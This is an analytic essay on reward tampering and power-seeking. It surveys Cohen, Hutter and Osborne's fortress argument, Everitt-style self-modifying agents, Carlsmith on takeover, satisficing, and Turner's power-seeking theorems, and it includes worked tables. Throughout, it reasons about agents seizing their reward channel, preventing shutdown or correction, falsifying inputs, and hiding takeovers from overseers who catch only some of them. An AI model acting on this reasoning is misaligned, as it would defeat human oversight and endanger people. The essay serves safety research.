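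$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent can raise its score in the first sum by changing the future settings Θₜ, which don't appear in the second. Suppose the agent's current function gives 1 point per rock and the agent expects to deliver three rocks. It could edit the function to give 1,000 points per rock. An ordinary agent would count this as a gain of 2,997 points, but an agent using its current function would count 3 points with or without the edit, so it would gain nothing by making it.

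Such an agent might still care about its reward function for a different reason. A new function would change how it acts later, and those later actions might score badly by the present one. The paper distinguishes two designs:

- An agent that takes this into account wants to preserve its reward function. On the grid, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent that ignores it plans as if its current function will choose all its later actions. It has no reason either to protect the function or to change it. It doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

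The choice between them is a trade-off between protecting the function from accidents and letting people correct it. The paper cites analyses suggesting that, of two common learning methods, some versions of SARSA naturally take later changes into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

Both results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. Both results also require the reward to depend on the state of the world, not on the function's later settings. For the agent that takes later changes into account, the function must also reveal nothing about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

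None of this stops an agent from falsifying the input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and visiting a special square adds a picture of a diamond to its view, like a photograph taped to a camera lens. The plan that yields the most reward is to collect four fake diamonds and then look at the goal area. The reward function is unchanged, but the reward depends on what appears in the agent's view. Such an agent could have a lasting reason to keep the false picture in place. If it also takes later changes into account, it has a reason to protect the reward function that counts the fake diamonds.

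Hibbard's model-based utility functions offer a way to avoid this problem. They calculate utility from the agent's beliefs about the world, so the agent gains nothing from a picture of the world that it knows is false. Observations still matter because they keep those beliefs accurate. Hibbard adds that agents without reward signals have no exact counterpart to the wire in the rat's brain.

It is hard to make the reward function interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90% sure a hidden state is 1 and 10% sure it is 2. It might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and, after further training, store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old order would then start rewarding the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this could have a reason to stop its own model of the world from changing. An agent might also reach a belief state for which the reward function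 gives more reward than it should. The method avoids wireheading only if the function correctly identifies from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has done the task.

### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

The case against collapse depends on an agent judging changes to its goal by the goal it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating it. While the agent still has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and once it has abandoned the goal, the failure no longer concerns a goal it has.

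Their position resembles one side of an older debate about what coherence between means and ends requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" view, on which an agent that intends an end but not the means it believes necessary can become coherent by intending the means, giving up the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Critics object that these options don't seem equally rational. For instance, giving up the belief seems worse than either of the others.

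Readers challenged the paper in a LessWrong discussion, *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One of them adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to the paper, she is not irrational at any point if she doesn't press it. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that she must keep the goal to paint it.

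The paper's answer is that means-rationality doesn't forbid agents from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail. The critic thought that agents are already irrational about means when they don't take a necessary step towards something they want now, whether or not they will still want it when the failure comes.

For an agent that plans by forecasting results, the critic's argument is stronger. If Marian scores both futures by whether the wall ends up blue, pressing the button scores higher. But Southan's claim is narrower than saying that such an agent would give up its goal. In the discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes it more likely to be achieved, and says that the paper doesn't predict that AIs will modify themselves. Southan also allows that an agent may have other reasons for keeping its goals.

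Another commenter reduced the disagreement to how an agent adds up the value of future states. It can judge each state by the values it has today, or by the values it will have when that state arrives. The first kind of agent protects its values, while the second would switch at once to values that are very easy to satisfy. The two kinds correspond closely to Everitt and colleagues' realistic and hedonistic agents. Southan rejected the comparison, because the paper's point is that dropping a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, whether or not it satisfies anything.

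Several commenters thought the argument applied only to extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each make ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer either action, but an agent that looks two steps ahead will avoid the change, unless its new goal would lead it to take the same second step anyway. Southan replied that short-sightedness has nothing to do with the argument.

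If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent could fall into the abulia trap without being irrational, but they don't identify a reason for it to do so. To predict whether a particular agent would fall into it, we still need to know how that agent scores a future in which it has changed.

The table sorts the agents by that rule. It assumes that each can carry out the changes it prefers.

| Agent | Response to a chance to rewrite itself | Result |
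|---|---|---|
| Wants its own code to output a high total | Rewrites the total, and perhaps the code that compares plans | Collapse, with no motive to expand or hide |
| Hedonistic, and counts time after shutdown as full utility | Makes its utility function return 1 for everything | Indifferent to shutdown |
| Hedonistic, and counts time after shutdown as 0 | Makes the same change, then prevents shutdown or reversal | Lasting guardian |
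| Ignorant of the effects of self-modification | Has no preference, so it may damage itself | Unpredictable; may collapse by accident |
| Realistic reward-seeker | Seizes the reward channel and keeps its planner | Lasting guardian, while planning makes the signal safer |
| Realistic reward-seeker that trusts a generous Simpleton Gambit | Gives up its ability to choose | Collapse, with the reward still arriving |
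| Uses its current reward function and takes later changes into account | Protects the function, but may falsify its input | Guardian of the function, and of any false input |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Leaves the function alone, but may falsify its input | May guard a false input, but not the function |
| Has a model-based utility function that reads its beliefs correctly | Rejects changes that serve its present goal badly | Doesn't wirehead |

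## The argument that security always calls for more resources

A reward-seeking agent that has seized its reward channel and kept its ability to plan will keep guarding the channel, and matter and energy will help it do so. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the best-known argument that such an agent would never have enough of either.

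The argument has two steps. An agent built to do something useful comes to pursue its reward signal instead. It then finds that every extra unit of energy makes the signal slightly safer, so it competes with people for all the energy there is.

### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses a hypothetical magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. He explains that the example assumes away the usual worry that designers will measure the wrong thing. Problems still arise even though the box measures exactly what the designers care about.

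The designers point a camera at the box. Software reads the digits and passes the number to the agent as its reward. Since nobody can write a program that predicts the real world, the agent has to learn what makes the number rise. Two hypotheses fit everything it has experienced. Under the distal model, its reward equals the number on the box, and under the proximal model, it equals the number the camera captures, which is one stage closer to the agent's own computation.

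The two models make identical predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling a message from its referent, the thing the message is about. The designers send a high reward to indicate that the world is in a good state. The agent may conclude that sending the reward itself pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

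An observation can disprove the distal model. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The software reads the paper and delivers 1, so the agent drops the distal model and tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

Even an agent that thinks the proximal model is unlikely should run the test if it has enough steps left to benefit. Suppose it gives that model a 10% chance and loses one full step of reward by running the test. If the proximal model is right, the agent can collect 1 per step instead of 0.6, so over a million steps the test is worth about 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 40,000. Over five steps the test is worth only 0.2, which is less than the reward lost by running it, so the agent shouldn't run it.

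An interviewer asked whether the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal, such as a button, and that the proximal model could include it, so that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that can work.

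### Six assumptions

Cohen restates and defends the paper's assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first four assumptions imply that the agent would tamper with its reward, and the last two imply that it could defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.** Critics object that training by reward may produce an agent that isn't after reward at all. Cohen answers with an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each of them 50 times. To do well, it must work out from the score what counts as success and then pursue that. A commenter on the essay replied with the case of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than meditation, and who declines them because they would change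 the monk's goals. The monk understands a source of reward without seeking it. If the objection is right, the argument covers fewer agents, but it still covers any agent whose final goal is the signal.

2. **The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning something, and acts accordingly.** Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates this. It judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and it asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad. Some model will usually predict disaster from a novel experiment, so the agent avoids it. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in the field is more likely to produce agents that do experiment.

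3. **The agent has no strong initial bias against the proximal model.** This probably fails for a program that has only ever seen chessboards. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler idea than a planet with a computer on it, which simulates chess and stores the results in a memory cell. But an agent that does useful work in the world must already understand computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

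4. **The agent can test the two models cheaply.** An agent with a short horizon may find even a brief test too expensive. Cohen's essay also adds an exception that the paper had missed, an agent that stops seeing its reward and knows it. No test can then separate the models, so the agent should try to satisfy both. Cohen expects it to put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources to protecting it, while also devoting vast resources to improving the world. This exception removes the experiment and leaves the appetite for resources in place.

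5. **If nobody can think of a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.** The achievement in question is permanent control of the reward. Cohen has proposed a design that would block it, in which the agent and a human operator share a sealed room and the agent cares only about reward that arrives before the door opens. Outside such a room, the assumption treats our failure to think of an obstacle as evidence that there isn't one.

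6. **A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one, if winning is possible.** Cohen concedes that this comes close to defining "sufficiently advanced", and makes no claim about agents that are merely as clever as Einstein. The main doubt is whether other AIs would hold the agent in check. Cohen expects two equally matched agents to cooperate and leave people out, because a single system for deflecting comets would protect both their rewards. A weaker AI that people had assigned to supervise a stronger one would have no reason to object if the stronger one offered it maximal reward as well.

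### The fortress

Cohen and Hutter describe the second step in an article for The Conversation. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk. It would therefore want all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera. People need some of that energy to grow food. The same reasoning applies beyond Earth, since energy from the Sun or another star would also strengthen the fortress.

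Like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, an agent that had fooled its camera could still plan. If it had glued a photograph over the lens, it might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph, according to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford summary of the research.

The interviewers on Hear This Idea doubted that the agent would go so far, and suggested it would weigh the protection against the resources it would take. Cohen replied that people intuitively feel that using up energy is bad, but that it's unclear how anyone would build this feeling into an agent that only maximises reward. If the agent could raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so.

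They also asked why an agent able to build a defence against comets wouldn't just edit its own code. Cohen answered that the edit would be worth making only if the agent also secured the computer against shutdown, so it would have to take control of the world whether or not it edited its code.

### The price of another tenfold

Cohen is right that energy which serves no other purpose has no value to this agent except as protection. But getting it may involve danger, and danger to the camera is something the agent does care about. A simple model can compare the two. Let *E* be the resources the agent holds, in arbitrary units, and let its hazard rate per year be

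$$h(E)=0.001+\frac{0.01}{E}$$

The second term represents dangers that shrink as the agent acquires more resources, such as people who could switch it off. The constant 0.001 represents dangers that no amount of *E* can reduce. If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the agent's reward will last 1/*h* years on average.

An attempt to acquire more resources carries some probability *p* of ruin, in which the agent loses its reward channel at once. If success would raise the agent's expected duration from *T* to *T′*, the agent should make the attempt only when (1 − *p*)*T′* > *T*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *T*/*T′*. For a tenfold increase from *E*, this limit is 9/(*E* + 10).

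| Resources | Hazard rate per year | Expected duration in years | Highest risk of ruin worth taking to get here from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 500 | |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 909 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.00101 | 990 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.001001 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.0010001 | 999.9 | 0.09% |

The duration rises in every row, so more resources always help, as the fortress argument requires. But the risk worth taking to get them soon becomes tiny. An agent with 10 units should accept nearly even odds of destruction to reach 100, but an agent with 10,000 should turn down the next tenfold increase if it carries even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction. An agent that discounts future reward would accept less risk still. The same is true in Cohen's example, where cutting the chance of failure from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ gains the agent less than one part in a million, so it isn't worth a one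 in a million risk.

The result depends heavily on the constant. If resources could reduce every danger, the hazard rate would be 0.01/*E* and each tenfold increase in resources would multiply the expected duration by ten. The agent should then accept up to a 90% chance of ruin for each such increase, however much it already had. The fortress argument is strongest in this case. Otherwise, the dangers left after each expansion are mainly ones that more resources can't reduce.

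*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned AI of this kind might then accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that could fail. With the constant in place, the agent in the table has some of this caution without special training. It would choose 100 units for certain, which give it an expected 909 years, over a 90% chance of 10,000 units and a 10% chance of ruin, which give it an expected 899 years.

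### When taking more is nearly free

The fortress argument therefore works only if acquiring resources carries almost no risk. Carlsmith (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI takeover in general in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, arguing that the classic case for expecting a takeover relies on an AI so capable that it could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced one paperclip makes sense only if takeover requires almost no effort or risk.

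Carlsmith describes an AI choosing between its best peaceful option and an attempt at takeover. The appeal of the attempt depends on the chance of success, the value of what the AI would win, its objections to what it would have to do on the way, and how bad failure would be. In a later essay, Carlsmith explains that the choice is much simpler for an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough superiority to achieve complete domination. Failure is so improbable that the AI can ignore it, and there are so many routes to success that it can probably find one it doesn't object to. Even a slight preference for more power is then enough to favor takeover. Carlsmith thinks the argument is much less clear without that advantage.

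Trying to take the prize can also reduce its value. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom but can take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett objected that the framework leaves out the downsides of taking over the world by violence. A war that wrecked power stations and chip factories would leave a reward-seeker with fewer resources and more threats than a quiet conquest would.

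A vastly superior agent might still find the early steps easy to justify. In the table, an agent that could go from 10 units to 1,000 by disempowering everyone would nearly double its expected duration, so it should try if the risk of ruin is below about 49%. At a 1% risk, the attempt is well worth making, but a further expansion to 10,000 units at the same risk is not. Such an agent would be catastrophic for people and would then stop growing. Most of the threat to humanity comes from the early steps, where removing opponents makes the agent much safer, while the argument that it would take a galaxy depends on the later steps.

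The later steps may be less dangerous, however. Once nobody is left to oppose it, the agent could send machines to mine an asteroid, where an accident would destroy the machines but not the camera. The risk of ruin could be far below 1%. This is probably the best reply for a defender of the fortress argument, because the agent would gain resources without risking what it already has.

Those machines could themselves become a danger if they are capable enough to work alone for long periods. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that an agent can protect itself by making copies of itself, or other agents that serve its goals, and spreading them out in space so that losing any one matters less. It adds that the agent will usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. An agent with 10,000 units that estimated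 a 1 in 500 chance that its mining fleet would eventually turn on it would do better to keep the fleet at home.

A copy is also less useful to some reward-seekers than to a paperclip maximiser, which values the copy's paperclips as much as its own. An agent that cares only about the number in one register gains nothing from a high number in another register a light year away, though it could still use distant machines as guards or suppliers.

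Cohen says in the interview that once an agent is all but certain of maximal reward forever, with perhaps a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of losing it, doing things that nobody has done before becomes less attractive, because something might go wrong. Cohen was explaining why the agent wouldn't take its own computer apart, but the same caution also counts against endless growth. Moving an asteroid or launching the first self-replicating spacecraft could easily carry a risk greater than 10⁻¹⁰.

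A cautious agent could wait until it understood the risk better. In the table, an agent with 1,000 units loses only about three days of expected reward by delaying its next expansion for a year. It should therefore wait whenever another year of testing would cut the chance of ruin by more than about 1 in 100,000. This favours slow expansion but doesn't rule expansion out. An agent with thousands of years to test its spacecraft might get the risk below every limit in the table, provided that no rival is expanding in the meantime and testing can reveal the remaining danger.

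### Cohen's estimate

Cohen wrote the follow-up essay for a competition on the risks of AI. In it, he puts numbers on the argument by estimating the chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, assuming developers deploy human-level AI by 2070. Cohen lists the ways humanity might survive, assigns each a deliberately optimistic probability, and adds the probabilities as though no two of these outcomes could happen together.

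| Route to survival | Optimistic probability |
|---|---|
| Governments successfully enforce laws against dangerous agents | 20% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using ordinary means or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using a very advanced AI that breaks one of the assumptions | 13% |
| Fewer than ten developers ever run such agents carelessly | 3% |
| Every agent that careless developers run happens to break an assumption | 10% |

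The total is 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Cohen is less confident in some of the six assumptions than the last row might suggest, allowing a 40% chance that at least two in five of these agents won't weigh the value of learning rationally, and a 30% chance that the test will require more than a small sacrifice for at least three in ten. But humanity survives this way only if every careless developer's agent breaks at least one assumption, and Cohen thinks a single exception would be enough to kill everyone.

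Readers disagreed about how much the essay had established. Some praised it for making a familiar worry precise. Others disliked its appeal to peer review, and Cohen changed the title after one said it seemed to present the probabilities themselves as peer-reviewed. Another reader noticed that most people estimating the risk of a catastrophe consider everything that would have to happen for it to occur, whereas Cohen considered what would have to happen to prevent it. As a result, any route to survival that Cohen overlooked counts towards the 39%.

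Cohen used success at video games as evidence that capable agents must pursue reward. One commenter replied that an agent that seizes its reward would score badly at most video games, so the best players may be agents that want to play well. The reply works if success means the reward the agent receives, but it assumes its conclusion if success means playing the game as its designers intended.

The commenter who proposed the monk also couldn't see how the six assumptions alone lead to catastrophe. They support the claim that an agent would tamper with its reward and could defeat people who resisted, but they don't establish how much risk it would take for a little more security or how much energy it would leave for anyone else. Cohen's calculation treats catastrophe as certain if the assumptions hold and nobody intervenes. Someone who accepted all of Cohen's other numbers, but thought there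 was a 50% chance that such an agent would leave people enough to live on, would put the minimum risk from this argument at about 20%.

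## Which reward goals can be satisfied with few resources

An agent leaves something for others only if there is a point at which taking more no longer pays. Let *V*(*E*) be the highest expected value that an agent can achieve with resources *E*, judged by its own goal. The goal is satiable if there is some modest stock *E*\* such that, for every larger *E*,

$$V(E)-V(E^*)\le C(E^*,E)$$

Here *C* is the loss the agent expects from the effort, delay and danger of acquiring the extra resources, measured in the same units as *V*. "Modest" means roughly on the scale of a power station.

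Some goals can be satisfied with few resources however easy it is to expand, because extra resources add nothing. Others can be satisfied with few resources only because expanding is difficult. An agent with the second kind of goal might stay put while rivals surround it, then start expanding once they have gone.

"Wanting reward" could mean at least six different things for an agent that controls its reward channel. In the table, *h* is the hazard rate per step and γ is the discount factor.

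| What the agent wants | Value it can reach | Do resources keep paying? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest possible number | About 2ⁿ with *n* bits of memory | Yes, without limit |
| As many reward moments as possible | The number of steps it runs | Yes, while energy buys more steps |
| A capped signal for as long as possible | 1/*h* | Only while they reduce the hazard rate |
| A capped signal, discounted | 1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)) | Very little once *h* is far below 1 − γ |
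| A single payment | The chance of receiving it | Only until it arrives |
| A good enough chance of success | 1 above the threshold, 0 below it | Not above the threshold |

### Larger numbers and faster clocks

Each extra bit of memory roughly doubles the largest number a register can hold. An agent that values reward in proportion to the number in its register should therefore accept almost a 50% chance of ruin to gain one more bit, and up to 99.9% to gain ten. It might turn everything it could reach into a single register. A more compact notation would fit larger numbers in the same space, but more space would still allow larger ones.

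An agent that cares only about the register it started with doesn't need ever more resources to increase its reward, since a 64-bit register, for example, can't hold a number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In Aslanides's simulation, the agent could gain no more reward once it reached a similar limit in the programming language. But training may not determine whether an agent acquires the goal "make this register as high as it will go" or "make the number as large as possible". If its register never grew during training, both goals would have led to the same actions.

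An agent can also collect more reward by running faster. If the signal is capped at 1 per step and the agent doesn't discount, running twice as fast collects as much reward as living twice as long. Every step uses energy, so the agent can always use more energy.

If an agent discounts reward by the step, its total reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), however fast its clock runs. It might still want to run faster for safety. If dangers arrive at a constant rate per second, running a thousand times faster divides the hazard rate per step by a thousand. The agent can then fit nearly all the future it cares about into a short time, and a better processor may require far fewer resources than strong physical defenses. If it discounts by the second instead, doubling its speed doubles its total reward, which gives it a reason to seek more energy.

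### How much safety is worth to an impatient agent

Suppose the signal is 1 at every step until something permanently destroys the channel. The reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ and has a probability of (1 − *h*)ᵗ of arriving, so the total is

$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-h)^t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

The next table shows what the agent gains by cutting its hazard rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 per step. The last column gives the highest risk of immediate ruin that it should accept to make this improvement.

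| Discount factor | Value at *h* = 0.001 | Value at *h* = 0.000001 | Ratio | Acceptable risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 10.00 | 1.009 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 999 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 9,901 | 10.9 | 91% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The same thousandfold reduction in the hazard rate *h* raises the value by about 0.9% when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and about elevenfold when γ is 0.9999. When both *h* and 1 − γ are small, the value is close to 1/((1 − γ) + *h*). Discounting therefore has the same effect as an extra hazard rate of 1 − γ that the agent cannot reduce by acquiring more matter, so the agent has little reason to push *h* far below 1 − γ.

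How patient an agent is depends on the length of a step as well as the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a reward about 6,900 steps away is worth half as much as an immediate one. That delay is less than two hours if a step lasts a second, and about 19 years if a step lasts a day. An agent with one-second steps would have almost no interest in a voyage to another star, even though it looks patient in the table.

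Delay also affects the value of an improvement, which the table assumes is instant. If new defences take 1,000 steps to build and the hazard rate stays at 0.001 until then, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 can still raise its value from 909 to about 3,900. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same project adds less than 0.0002 of a single reward, so it would not be worthwhile if the agent had to give up even a small fraction of a reward to complete it.

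However, designers can't rely on a low discount factor alone, because it is a setting in the training method and the trained agent may discount the future differently.

### Ten paperclips

An agent whose reward is limited can still put unlimited effort into being sure of it. *Superintelligence 12* summarises Bostrom's example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent appears to have made them, it can always do better by becoming more certain that there are really ten than by stopping.

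Suppose the agent is 99% sure of its count and builds a separate counting machine that is wrong 1% of the time. If the machine agrees, the agent's confidence rises to about 99.99%. A second independent machine that also agreed would raise it to about 99.9999%. Each gain is roughly a hundredth of the one before, so *V* rises more and more slowly but never stops rising. *C* is zero because the agent has no other use for its time or materials.

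Gallow describes an agent whose task is equally limited but who behaves quite differently. Its only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would be irrational, because every such precaution would delay the delivery.

Discounting also reduces the resources needed by an agent that wants to receive reward only once. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting ten steps reduces the reward's value by about a tenth. An agent that is already 95% sure of receiving the reward can raise its chances by at most five percentage points, so it should take the reward immediately rather than wait ten steps.

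If an agent doesn't discount future rewards, even a single reward could justify enormous preparations. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion imagined an AI that expects people to interrupt its paperclip-making and decides that taking over the planet first is safer. Long afterwards, an armoured factory with many layers of backup makes exactly ten paperclips, and then the factory and the AI shut down forever. The commenter thought the odds wouldn't necessarily favour this plan, but expected them to favour it more often for a more powerful AI.

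Another commenter suggested adding an instruction to do nothing afterwards and leave the world undisturbed, and argued that anyone able to specify "make ten paperclips" should be able to specify this too. The reply was that the AI has to disturb the world a little to get the metal. If the instruction applies only once the paperclips exist, the AI could first remove everyone who might interfere.

An agent that wants a single reward has less to do after receiving it than the paperclip agent. It can't increase or lose a reward it has already received, so all its later actions are equally good, unless it doubts its memory and can arrange another reward. An agent that wants its reward signal to stay at 1 never reaches the point where all actions are equally good, because its future reward is always uncertain.

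### Stopping at good enough

A natural remedy is to let the agent stop once it is, say, 95% certain. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who in 1956 suggested agents that "satisfice", meaning they carry out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. Such an agent has no motive to improve on a plan that passes.

A satisficer also has no motive to avoid a plan that goes much further than its goal requires. If hiding gives it a 96% chance of success and conquest gives it 99.9999%, both plans pass a 95% threshold, and it may choose whichever it considers first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that building a powerful agent to pursue the goal without restraint is a sure way to satisfice. For the same reason, a satisficer that can modify itself has no reason not to become a maximiser.

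A "good enough" threshold is also demanding unless the period is short or the world is already very safe. To be 95% sure that its signal will last a year, an agent needs a hazard rate of about 5% per year, but to be equally sure that it will last a million years, it needs a rate of about 1 in 20 million per year.

Penalizing effort gives the agent a reason to stop acquiring resources. In the model used to test the fortress argument, the hazard rate was 0.001 + 0.01/*E* per year, so the signal lasts 1,000*E*/(*E* + 10) years on average. If the agent loses the equivalent of 0.01 years of reward for each unit of resources it acquires, it should stop at 990 units, where the gain from another unit no longer exceeds the penalty. But if resources can reduce every danger, the average duration is 100*E* years. Each unit then adds 100 years, so a penalty of 0.01 years would not restrain the agent.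 A fixed penalty above 100 years would stop it from acquiring anything. For the agent to acquire some resources and then stop, the penalty per unit would have to rise as its stock grew.

It is also difficult to decide what to count as the AI's effort. A commenter who proposed an energy limit in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion said that it would somehow have to include all activity under the AI's control. Otherwise the AI could leave the work to other machines. Low effort doesn't guarantee low harm either, since disabling a city's power supply may take much less energy than building a solar farm.

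The penalty for using resources must also be part of the agent's final goal. If the designers only subtract it from the reward signal, an agent that takes control of the reward channel can set the signal to 1 and ignore the penalty.

### An agent that cares only about 0 and 1

Another proposal is to build an agent that treats every reward other than 0 or 1 as 0. If *R* is the reward it receives, it chooses its actions as if the reward were

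$$R'=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } R\in\{0,1\}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule has to be part of how the agent makes decisions, because it could remove a restriction that applied only to the signal. The agent gains nothing from a larger register, which also makes it easier to deter. An agent that wants ever larger numbers can ignore any finite punishment if it expects a big enough reward from a takeover. An agent with binary rewards can never get more than 1, so it should leave the channel alone whenever

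$$P(\text{reward}=1\mid\text{takeover})<P(\text{reward}=1\mid\text{no takeover})$$

Suppose overseers catch 90% of takeovers, wrongly accuse 6% of honest agents, and give every accused agent zero reward. Honesty then succeeds 94% of the time and takeover 10%. To spare honest agents, the overseers might roll a die for each accused agent and punish it only on a six. Honesty would then succeed 99% of the time, but takeover would succeed 85% of the time, so the deterrent would be much weaker.

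An agent that hides well is harder to deter. If the overseers go back to punishing everyone they accuse but catch only 5% of takeovers, takeover succeeds 95% of the time and the agent prefers it. A fast agent might also finish a takeover before anyone could respond. Once in control, an agent with a binary reward would have no larger reward to seek, but it would still have reason to guard the reward channel, because it would want the highest possible chance of receiving 1.

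### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove that agents with a very wide range of goals will take whatever resources they can. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent shares its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one, which may use up resources or produce more. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. It is indifferent to a region whose state doesn't affect that total.

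"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces extra. Its example is building solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. The paper also counts space travel as an instrumental goal that many agents would share, because reaching more regions gives an agent more resources and more places to arrange as it likes.

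They prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from a region under three conditions:

- The agent is indifferent to the region, or cares about it less than it stands to gain elsewhere.
- The region offers a cheap lunch that fits with the agent's plans for other regions.
- The resources from it allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without outside resources.

If the extra resources don't improve anything, their proof shows only that taking them can be one of several equally good strategies.

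They illustrate the result with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, it will burn all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. It also changes the other regions, setting their bits to 1 or burning them for energy to use elsewhere.

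Suppose the agent cares about only one bit, its reward register, and that bit is already 1. Burning the rest of the universe can't improve its score, so the third condition fails. The agent may still burn it, since doing so wouldn't lower its score in this model, but the theorem doesn't show that it has a reason to.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who expects an AI to leave people alone must show that the resources in our region aren't worth taking. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Their argument applies well to a paperclip maximiser, which can always use more energy to make paperclips. But an agent that has finished setting its reward register has a reason to take the energy only if it has some further use for it, such as defending the register.

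Their model would need changes to include that use. It has no chance events, so an expansion can't fail through bad luck, and it treats the agent as separate from the universe, which they say makes self-preservation awkward to study. Suppose we add a register that needs one unit of energy per step to stay at 1, and score the agent at every step. The agent would then want one unit for each step it planned to last, so the total would depend on its horizon, which is not fixed in the theorem.

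### What most reward functions favour

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that earn a reward for each state they visit. They define power as the ability to do well under a range of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

*V*\* is the highest total discounted reward that the agent can get from state *s* under reward function *R*. The expectation is an average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor approaches 1.

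One way to compare two actions is to take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, and neither action's futures can be reached by taking the other. Then the first action, which keeps more options open, is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the second.

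For example, suppose an agent can shut down, go to room A or go to room B, and exactly one of these outcomes gives a reward. Staying on is best in two of the three possible cases. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to a single "game over" state and survival keeps thousands of outcomes open. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward without discounting does best by avoiding immediate death, although few of these functions resemble the game's real score.

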